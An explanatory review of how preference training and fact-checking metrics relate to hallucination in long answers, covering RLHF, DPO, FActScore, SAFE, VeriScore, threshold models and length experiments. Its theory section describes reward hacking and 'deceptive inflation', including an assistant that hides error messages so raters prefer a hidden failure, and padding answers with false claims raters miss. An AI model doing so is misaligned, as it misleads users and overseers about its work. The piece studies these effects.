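# Does rewarding detail make language models hallucinate in long answers?

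## How ratings train a model, and how long answers are checked for facts

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI turn one into a chat assistant by training it further, partly on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same question and pick the best one, and the developers then adjust the model to write more answers like the ones people picked. Assistants also hallucinate, which means they state things as fact that are false or that no source supports. The ratings may contribute to this, because people often pick the more detailed answer, which makes more factual claims and so has more chances to be wrong.

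*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested three commercial systems with the prompt "Tell me a bio of ..." for 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. An assistant could answer in two sentences, saying who the person is, where they come from and what they did, or in twelve, adding schooling, first jobs, major works with their years, prizes and later life. Someone who asked for a biography will probably prefer the longer answer because it tells them more. In that study, ChatGPT gave about 4.4 separate facts per sentence. At that rate, two sentences contain about nine claims and twelve contain about 53. If one claim in ten is wrong, the short answer has about one error and the long one about five.

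Assuming a flat error rate also understates the errors in long answers. In all three systems, facts late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. Min and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nationality and profession appear more often in the training text than other details of a person's life, and partly because early mistakes lead to later ones. Readers can't see these errors from the text alone, because an invented prize looks just like a real one.

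### The training steps

Before it is trained on human judgements, a model has only learned to continue text. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that had been through the later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

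The standard recipe for training a model with human feedback comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It begins with **supervised fine-tuning**. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to some 13,000 prompts, then trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The answers averaged only 38 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for prompts the contractors had made up and 88 for prompts from customers, so this stage was unlikely to teach the model to be long-winded.

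Next the team collected **preference data**. A contractor, acting as a rater, saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair becomes a record of which answer won. The record does not hold the reason. A rater who liked an answer for its accuracy and a rater who liked it for its extra details leave the same mark. Ouyang and colleagues also put helpfulness to the user first at this stage, and asked raters to give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The rater may now be another language model. Lambert reports that such synthetic preferences do about as well in academic work, though the leading companies still guard their human data as an advantage over competitors.)

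Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply, so the team trained a stand-in for the raters, the **reward model**. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, *r*. Training fits these numbers to the pairs through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. The InstructGPT reward model does not look anything up. It learns whatever features of the text predict the person's choice, and if the longer answer in a pair usually won, length is one of those features. This is called length bias. ChatGLM's developers rebalanced their data to counter it, and *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) attributes it to people's preference for longer, well-structured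 answers.

Then comes **reinforcement learning**. The model writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What the algorithm maximises is, roughly,

score of the answer − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the supervised model)

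The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the supervised model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers need this penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. If the penalty is too small, the model being trained can find answers that score well but are no better for the user, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to drop the separate reward model. The best possible model under the objective above has a known mathematical form, which can be solved for the reward. An answer's reward equals β times the log of the probability ratio in the formula, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the language model's own probabilities can go straight into the Bradley–Terry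 formula. Training then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO is simpler than training a separate reward model, but it still learns the raters' tastes from the pairs.

Preference training is now only one of the methods developers use to finish a model. Lambert describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, such as those in mathematics or coding. This method does not suit long factual answers because, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, nobody has a dependable automatic test for whether a page of prose is true. Researchers have only approximate fact-checkers for this.

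### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Judging a whole biography as simply true or false is not very informative, because one wrong date would make an otherwise accurate page count as false. Judging each sentence is not much better, since 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues therefore split each answer into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information (they call them atomic facts). They check each claim against a source and count how many it supports.

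Write *T* for the number of claims in an answer and *S* for the number that the source supports. The usual measures are then:

- **Factual precision**, *P* = *S* / *T*, the share of claims with support.
- **Detail level**, which is *S* itself. Chen and colleagues keep this apart from length, because a model can lengthen an answer with inventions.
- **Recall at K**, *R* = min(1, *S* / *K*). Nobody has a list of everything worth knowing about a person, so a fixed number *K* stands in for the amount of information a user wants.
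- **F1@K** = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

The last two exist because precision alone is easy to game. Huang and Chen (2024) note in *FACTALIGN* that a model could score very high by stating only the one thing it is surest of. The first row of the invented figures below, where *K* is 20, shows this. Every unsupported claim in these figures is also false.

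| Answer | Claims (*T*) | Supported (*S*) | False | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Shorter answer | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Longer answer | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

For the shorter answer, the calculation is 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.40. The longer answer does better on every score but contains three more false claims. A rise in a model's precision or F1 therefore doesn't show whether users now read fewer false claims. That requires the count, *T* − *S*. Which matters more depends on how the answer is used. Someone who looks up one fact has a 35% chance of getting a false one from the longer answer, compared with 40% from the shorter. Someone who copies the whole biography into a document copies seven errors from the longer answer instead of four.

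Precision and F1@K can also rank real models differently. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, *HalluLens* (2025) cites Claude 3 Haiku as the most precise model, at 92.8%, but that model's F1@64 was only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 when *K* was 178. F1@K is designed to reward detail only up to *K* supported claims, so whoever picks *K* decides how much detail is enough.

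FActScore, from Min and colleagues, is one of three fact-checkers that recur in this literature. It checks biographies against Wikipedia, reports only precision, and leaves out prompts that the model declined to answer. It splits the whole text into claims without replacing pronouns, so a claim can mention "his" film credits without identifying the person.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues released in 2024 along with LongFact, extends the method to open topics. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague ones so that each makes sense alone, discards those irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google Search. Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K, basing *K* on the answer lengths that people prefer.

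Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both tools treat every statement as checkable. SAFE, for example, extracted "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states in the world, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It uses neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to, then checks the claims with Google Search, as SAFE does. For each kind of question, *K* is the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers. Raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims in 334 of 360 judgements, though the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check because of its cost, which probably favoured VeriScore somewhat. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5 and setting *K* to the median number of supported claims.

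The tools split text into claims differently, so their scores can't be compared. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, which is correct only if every part of it is true. FActScore limits each claim to one piece of information, so it would split the sentence into about three, and a wrong year would make only one of them false.

VeriScore also labels a claim "unsupported" when the search results neither support nor contradict it. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. The hallucinations such a tool counts are therefore mostly claims for which the search found too little evidence, and some of them will be true. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports further weaknesses,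 including credit for true claims that do not address the question. In the paper's tests, VeriScore found about 28 claims per biography from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and support for 12 of them.

### Why raters might reward detail

Checking an answer claim by claim takes time. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, at a cost of about $4 per biography. That works out to ten to sixteen minutes each, even with a language model drafting the list of claims. Software is faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that the original VeriScore took about 100 seconds and some 60 calls to models and search engines to check an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, though Chen and colleagues got the time under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. A rater ranking nine biographies of the length ChatGPT wrote in 2023 would first have to look up more than 300 claims.

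Raters may choose the more detailed answer for at least two reasons. The **preference explanation** is that they value detail itself and accept some errors to get it, even errors they can see. The **checking explanation** is that they reward the detailed answer because they miss its errors.

Raters who can check every claim may prefer a shorter answer with fewer errors. Suppose a rater gives an answer one point for each claim they believe is true and subtracts *c* points for each claim they know is false. If the rater checks nothing, the two longest answers in the table score 10 and 20, so the longer one wins whatever *c* is. If the rater catches every error, the scores are 6 − 4*c* and 13 − 7*c*. The longer answer then wins only if *c* is below 7/3, and the shorter one wins if *c* is above it.

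If the preference explanation is right, *c* is small, and most raters will still choose detail when shown the errors. If the checking explanation is right, *c* is large but raters didn't see the errors, so their choices should move towards the more accurate or more cautious answer once they can. Both could be partly right, and *c* surely varies with the subject, since a wrong year in a film star's life matters less than a wrong dose of a drug.

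A fact-checking tool on the rater's screen would improve the preference data if the checking explanation is right. If the preference explanation is right, the tool would change little, and developers would have to reward accuracy separately from what raters choose. Ordinary preference data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because when raters choose without checking, *c* has no effect on their recorded choices.

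## Theory: why rewarding detail can produce false claims

The error counts for the two biographies in the last section follow a general formula. If an answer makes *n* claims, each independently true with probability *p*, it will contain *n*(1 − *p*) false claims on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, that chance is 23% for an answer with five claims and 64% for one with twenty, although factual precision is 95% in both cases. For the two biographies, at one error in ten claims, the chance is 61% for the nine claims of the short answer and over 99% for the 53 claims of the long one.

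Errors in real answers are not independent. Min and colleagues suspected that early mistakes lead to later ones, and a model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong. The average number of false claims is still *n*(1 − *p*), because averages add whether or not the claims are linked. But the chance of at least one error changes. If twenty claims were always either all true or all false, that chance would be 5% instead of 64%, and any answer with an error would contain twenty false claims.

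The claims a model adds to make an answer longer also tend to be the doubtful ones. Part of the reason is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech distinguish facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary ones, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other examples. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

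The proof compares writing with judging. Any language model can be used to judge whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Such a judge makes many mistakes about arbitrary facts that it has barely seen, because it can't work them out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the judge's. The result assumes that the model is weakly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text, which pretraining encourages. The proof doesn't explain every invention, since models often make up references even though published books and articles are mentioned repeatedly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of the paper, suggests that the way a neural network stores such facts could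 be the cause.

Facts that appear only once in the training data probably become more common as a biography goes on, which would fit Min and colleagues' finding that later facts are wrong more often. Later training could still teach the model to leave out claims it is likely to get wrong, so these errors aren't inevitable in a finished assistant. Whether it learns to do this depends on how the reward scores doubtful claims.

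### A rater and one more claim

This model is this reference's own illustration. The rater in the last section either checked nothing or caught every error and subtracted *c* points for each. Real raters are somewhere in between, so in this model the rater catches a false claim with probability *d*. A claim that passes earns *a* points, whether or not it is true. A claim that the rater catches loses *b* points, the penalty called *c* in the last section.

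Suppose the model considers adding a claim that is true with probability *p*. The rater catches it as false with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and otherwise it passes. The average gain from adding it is therefore

*a* × [1 − (1 − *p*)*d*] − *b* × (1 − *p*)*d* = *a* − (1 − *p*)*d*(*a* + *b*)

The gain is positive when

*p* > 1 − *a* / (*d*(*a* + *b*))

A model trained on this rater's choices for long enough would include every claim above the threshold and drop the rest. When *d* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), the threshold is negative, so adding any claim, even an invented one, raises the expected reward. For example, a rater who dislikes an error three times as much as they like a true claim still rewards invented claims on average if they catch fewer than one error in four.

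Suppose two raters both have *a* = 1. The first dislikes errors strongly (*b* = 3) but misses half of them (*d* = 0.5). The second notices every error (*d* = 1) but dislikes errors less (*b* = 1). Both thresholds are 0.5, so a model trained on either rater would write the same answers. The first rater fits the checking explanation and the second fits the preference explanation, so the trained model's behaviour can't show which explanation is right.

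Changing *d* can separate the two raters. If the first rater gets a tool that catches every error, their threshold rises to 0.75, while the second rater's stays at 0.5 because they already see every error. With perfect checking the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*), which depends only on what the rater values. An experiment therefore has to measure where raters' choices end up when they get help with checking, as well as whether those choices change. Some change is likely whenever *b* is above zero and the raters were missing errors before. For example, the tool would move a rater with *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.6 from a threshold of about 0.17 to 0.5, and they would still be rewarding claims that are barely more likely to be true than false.

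Suppose the model could make six claims, whose probabilities of being true are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Threshold | Raters who produce it (*a* = 1) | Claims made | Expected true | Expected false | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | *b* = 3, *d* = 1 | 3 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 32% |
| 0.5 | *b* = 3, *d* = 0.5; or *b* = 1, *d* = 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 59% |
| 0 | *b* = 3, *d* = 0.25; or *b* = 0, *d* = 1 | 6 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 97% |

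(The last column again assumes independent errors.) Doubling the number of claims from three to six adds 1.2 true claims and 1.8 false ones. The longest of the three answers has the highest detail level and the lowest precision, 64% compared with 88% for the shortest. So rewarding detail can raise an answer's error rate as well as its length, because the added claims are the ones the model is least sure of.

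Raters probably don't catch all errors equally often, which makes the problem worse. Someone rating a film star's biography may well notice the wrong nationality but will hardly ever notice the wrong year for a minor prize. With *b* = 3, a claim whose errors the rater catches nine times in ten needs a *p* of at least 0.72 to be worth including. If the rater catches only one in ten, any claim raises the expected reward, whatever its *p*. The model is likely to get obscure details wrong, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give, and raters are least likely to check those details. Training would then tend to remove the errors raters notice and leave the others, which would make the assistant look more accurate than it is.

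Poor checking also rewards a confident tone. Suppose the model can mark a claim as uncertain, and that a marked claim earns half a point if it passes and loses nothing if the rater catches it. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, stating the claim flatly scores higher whenever (1 − *p*)*d* is below 1/7. If the rater catches every error, the model scores best by stating flatly only claims with *p* above 0.86. If the rater catches one error in ten, it scores best by stating every claim flatly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, attributes overconfidence to raters who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In this calculation, the half-point a passing claim loses by being marked represents that preference, and weak checking adds to its effect.

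A developer could respond by penalizing length. If each claim loses *k* points whether or not it is true, the threshold becomes 1 − (*a* − *k*)/(*d*(*a* + *b*)). For the rater with *b* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, a half-point penalty raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, as much as perfect checking would. This works only if the rater catches some errors. If *d* is zero, all claims earn *a* − *k*, so the penalty can shorten the answer but can't favor true claims over false ones.

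The illustration is simplified. It gives the fiftieth claim as many points as the first, although most readers would value it less. It also assumes that the model knows *p* for each claim, when it may know only the average. The six claims in the table have an average *p* of 0.64, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would make all six at a threshold of 0.5, with an expected 2.15 false claims instead of 0.75. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a similar scoring rule for short questions gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

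### Raters who see only part of what happened

The rater with *b* = 3 who misses half the errors is one case of a more general problem, for which there is a theorem. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what a system learns from people who see only part of what it did. The system carries out a task, and what happened has a true value to the rater, *G*. The rater sees only a record of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. They then choose between two records by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score *r* replaced by the value they expect under that belief.

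Ordinary preference training treats these choices as though the rater had seen everything. With enough data, the reward it learns is *G*_obs, which measures how good the system's work looks to the rater. The trained system therefore maximises the average of *G*_obs, which Lang and colleagues call *J*_obs, instead of the average true value, *J*. They track two kinds of mistake. The overestimation error, *E*⁺, is the average amount by which the rater overrates what happened, and the underestimation error, *E*⁻, is the average amount by which they underrate it. Two definitions follow, each comparing the trained system with another one:

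- **Deceptive inflation**: the system has a higher *E*⁺ and a higher *J*_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
- **Overjustification**: the system has a lower *E*⁻ but also a lower *J*. It gives the rater a more accurate picture of its good work, at a cost that isn't worth paying.

The theorem compares a system that is the best possible by *J*_obs but not by *J* with one that is the best possible by *J* but not by *J*_obs. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. By definition, *J*_obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. The first system has the higher *J*_obs and the lower *J*, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues extend it to DPO.

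In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, they will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, and training will favour hiding errors. Their example of overjustification is an installation that prints nothing when it succeeds. A rater who suspects that the assistant skipped the step will prefer a long log that proves it was done, even though they would rather not read one. The paper also compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

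Neither example is a long factual answer, where the rater sees every word. What they can't see is whether the words are true. One can still fit such an answer into the theorem by treating the truth of each claim as part of what happened, and the text, together with whatever the rater looks up, as the record. (If the rater looks up claims at random, that choice has to count as part of what happened too, or the theorem's assumption fails.)

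On this reading, padding an answer with false detail is deceptive inflation if the checking explanation is right. For the rater with *b* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, the best answer contains the three surest of the six claims in the table, assuming that a false claim does three points of harm whether or not the rater catches it. This answer is worth 1.6 points, but the rater values it at 2.3 because the rater misses some errors. Training adds the claim with *p* = 0.6, which raises the rater's valuation to 2.5 points but lowers the answer's true worth to 1.0, so the overestimation error grows from 0.7 to 1.5. The rater overrates a single claim by (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*a* + *b*), which falls to zero as checking becomes perfect.

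The rater with *b* = 1 and *d* = 1 gets the same four claims but is not deceived, because they see each error and the fourth claim is worth the 0.2 points it seems to be worth. Lang and colleagues' theorem thus applies to the checking explanation but not to the preference explanation, in which raters knowingly accept the errors. Calling a padded answer deceptive therefore assumes something about what raters value.

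Overjustification fits long answers less well. The term would cover true detail that convinces a doubtful rater that a short answer was right, such as the working behind a figure or the sources for a date, when the reader would have been happier without it. A list of minor prizes doesn't support the date of birth in the first sentence. A rater may enjoy the list, but then they aren't underrating the short answer for lack of information, so the definition doesn't apply. It might apply if raters take length as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which the theorem permits because it allows any belief. Extra true detail could then correct a rater's undeserved doubt about a good answer, and extra false detail would inflate their opinion of a bad one.

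The theorem is limited because it compares the best possible systems and doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a system that stops training earlier. When Lang and colleagues tested it, the behaviour switched almost exactly where they had predicted, but they used small simulated tasks with an artificial rater, not language models writing answers. They also point out that the gap between *J*_obs and *J* disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that the assistant invents a quarter of its prizes could discount them accordingly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and such knowledge is even harder to get during training because the system keeps changing while people rate it.

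They also prove a limit on what developers can learn from preference data. Even if the developers know exactly what the rater believes on seeing each record, the rater's choices may fit several different sets of values. For example, developers can learn nothing about *b* from the choices of the rater in the last section who checks nothing, even if the developers know that *d* is zero.

### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

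False claims can arise even when grading doesn't reward detail and checks every answer perfectly. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has some chance of earning a point and can't score below zero, so guessing is always a better strategy than declining, however unsure the model is. The formal version of the argument requires only that each question have a correct answer other than declining and finitely many plausible answers.

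In the rater model this is the case *b* = 0 and *d* = 1. The grader catches every error but does not penalize it, so the average gain from a claim is *a* × *p*, which is positive for any claim that might be true. Here *a* is the point for a correct answer, not a reward for detail, since the question asks for one fact and the answer contains one claim. Better checking doesn't help, because with *b* = 0 the threshold is 1 − 1/*d*, which is never above zero. The remedy is to penalize errors by setting *b* above zero.

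Kalai and colleagues show that if a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the formula *b*/(*a* + *b*) with *a* = 1. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on rejecting doubtful cases. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies it to assistants that answer from a company's documents, with a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

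Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a wrong answer scored no lower than "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers note that its grading instructions still suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

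The 2026 version reports how this affects an attempt to reduce errors. The team gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, then had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. Its score with a penalty of 1, which is the share correct minus the share wrong, rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which means wrong answers fell from 28% to about 9%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the model lower, even though the method removed about two-thirds of its errors. The other three models also lost correct answers and gained on the penalised score.

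This is good evidence that the usual scores discourage caution. How this affects assistants' behavior is more of an inference, because benchmarks mostly affect a model indirectly, when developers choose data, methods and versions that score well. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so they don't present human raters as the source of the problem.

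It is also unclear whether models respond to penalties as the threshold rule predicts. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, their four models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. Moon ran a similar test on twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. The threshold hardly affected the models' decisions even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct.

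In these results, models read about a penalty in the prompt. The rater model instead describes a language model trained under one fixed penalty, which it never needs to know. Moon cites earlier work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model that was told the penalty responded weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties. This gives some support for treating the reward as a threshold, though only for short questions.

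For long answers, the theory must also account for how a grader combines the claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest applying their theory to biographies by counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they grant that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. Counting any falsehood as an error would discourage detail. Each added claim multiplies the chance of an error-free answer by *p*, so the best biography would contain only the one sentence most likely to be true.

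If a grader counts the true claims in a long answer and ignores the false ones, a model can raise its score by guessing. Recall at *K*, from the last section, works this way until the answer has *K* supported claims. F1@*K* is stricter because it includes precision, but it can still reward guessing. While *S* is below *K*, it simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), so an extra claim raises it on average whenever *p* is more than half the current score. The longer answer in the last section's table had an F1@20 of 0.65, so any extra claim with more than a 32.5% chance of being supported would raise its score on average. Training a model on F1@*K* could therefore reward some claims that are more likely to fail the check than to pass it.

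An assistant that makes up facts in long answers may have learned this from raters who like detail, from raters who miss errors, or from scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Tests with short questions can't separate the effect of liking detail from the effect of not penalizing wrong answers, because each answer makes at most one claim. To separate them, researchers have to let the number of claims vary and count the errors at each answer length.

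## Experiments that vary answer length and count the errors

In the last section's illustration, a longer answer contains more false claims partly because the model has already used the claims it is surest of. Researchers can test this without raters by asking one model for answers of several lengths and checking every claim.

### The same question at five lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had one model, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, write biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' test and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus. Between runs they changed only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

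They also built their own fact-checker, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation). Like FActScore, it checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, but if the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE runs one Google search and counts an error only if the search doesn't support the claim either. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore would reject a true claim about who directed one of his films, because only the film's own page names the director. Three people with full internet access checked 786 biographical claims. Their majority verdict matched BAFE's on 89% of the claims, SAFE's on 84% and FActScore's on 70%.

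Biographies had a factual precision of 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These averages understate the error rate of the added claims, because a long answer also contains the easy claims that a short one would make. The last column gives the error rates of the added claims, assuming that a 500-word answer makes five times as many claims as a 100-word answer and that the first fifth of them are as accurate as the short answer.

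| Subjects | Errors at 100 words | Errors at 500 words | Errors among the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 people | 5.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 140 other subjects | 1.9% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

On these assumptions, the added claims are wrong nearly twice as often as the first ones. A 500-word biography contains about 8.6 times as many errors as a 100-word one. If the error rate were constant, it would contain five times as many.

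The number of claims may not grow in proportion to the number of words. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Asking it for the shortest responses that would still persuade cut the words by 52% but the claims by only about a third. If the long biography makes only four times as many claims as the short one, the error rate among the added claims rises slightly, to 10.8%.

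The checker is a bigger worry, because BAFE disagreed with people on 11% of claims and precision fell by only four points. Disagreements spread evenly over all lengths wouldn't produce a decline, but long answers may contain more obscure details, which are harder to find in a search, so BAFE may reject more true claims in them. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports this kind of mistake in a judge that only compares answers with a reference. The judge wrongly flagged 52.9% of 138 answers that two people had found free of hallucination, and 23.2% after the researchers cut each answer to its core. BAFE looks claims up, so it should do better, but the real decline may be somewhat smaller than four points.

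An instruction about length can also change more than the length. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that specified length and structure cut the share of LongFact answers labelled as hallucinated from 83.6% to 12.3% in one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. GPT-5 mini labelled the answers from its own knowledge, and the researchers call their interpretation provisional. Zhao and colleagues specified only a word count, so a side effect this large is less likely in their experiment.

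Other researchers asked for more facts instead of more words. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models try to change the political opinions of British adults. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence led a 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. It was the most persuasive of the eight prompts, and the researchers found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But a model arguing for one side may pick a false claim because it helps the argument, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the models had no true claims left to use.

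### Running out of facts, or one error leading to another

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Error propagation**: one false claim leads the model to make others.
- **Long context**: the model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer.
- **Facts exhaustion**: the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and then has to fall back on details it is less sure of.

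If exhaustion causes the errors, leaving out the extra details removes them. If propagation causes them, an early error also leads to mistakes in claims that the model would otherwise have got right.

To look for propagation, they first turned each biography into a row of numbers, with 1 for a claim that failed the check and 0 for one that passed. If errors lead to more errors, the ones should cluster. The test for this is the autocorrelation at lag *k*:

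*r*_k = Σ(*x*_t − *x̄*)(*x*_t+k − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*_t − *x̄*)²

Here *x*_t is the number for claim *t*, and *x̄* is the average of the row, or the biography's error rate. An *r*_k of zero means an error at one claim doesn't help predict whether the claim *k* places later is wrong. The average *r*_k was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims (*k* = 1) and close to zero for claims two to eight places apart.

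Even the 0.1 may overstate propagation, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and one mistake can make both false. The formula could also miss propagation, because it subtracts each biography's own error rate. An early mistake that made everything after it less reliable would mostly raise *x̄* and leave little clustering to detect.

The flipped-factuality test partly addresses that blind spot. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued the biography separately from the original sentence and from the false one.

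| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Made false | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false opening lowered the second sentence's accuracy by half a point, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate than before. This is good evidence that one wrong detail does little harm to the rest of a biography. It is weaker evidence about serious mistakes, such as confusing two people, because the altered sentences were still 83% accurate and a wrong birthday has little effect on a list of films.

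One experiment tested whether errors increase because the model's context gets longer. It asked for a biography in two sections and checked only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. As the first section, on early life, grew from 100 words to about 400, the precision of the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly. This rules out the long-context explanation only for answers of a few hundred words. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models documents of 32,000 tokens and more, and most of them made up more answers as the documents got longer, though the models had not written that text themselves.

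To test whether the model runs out of reliable facts on a topic, Zhao and colleagues kept the answer length fixed and varied how much GPT-4o had to write about each topic. It wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same two topics in equal amounts, and they ran the two-topic prompt in both orders. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair. It was 88.27% against 86.02% for early life and career, and 85.35% against 82.49% for early life and personal life. Length alone can't explain the gap, since the answers were equally long, but running out of reliable facts on one topic would.

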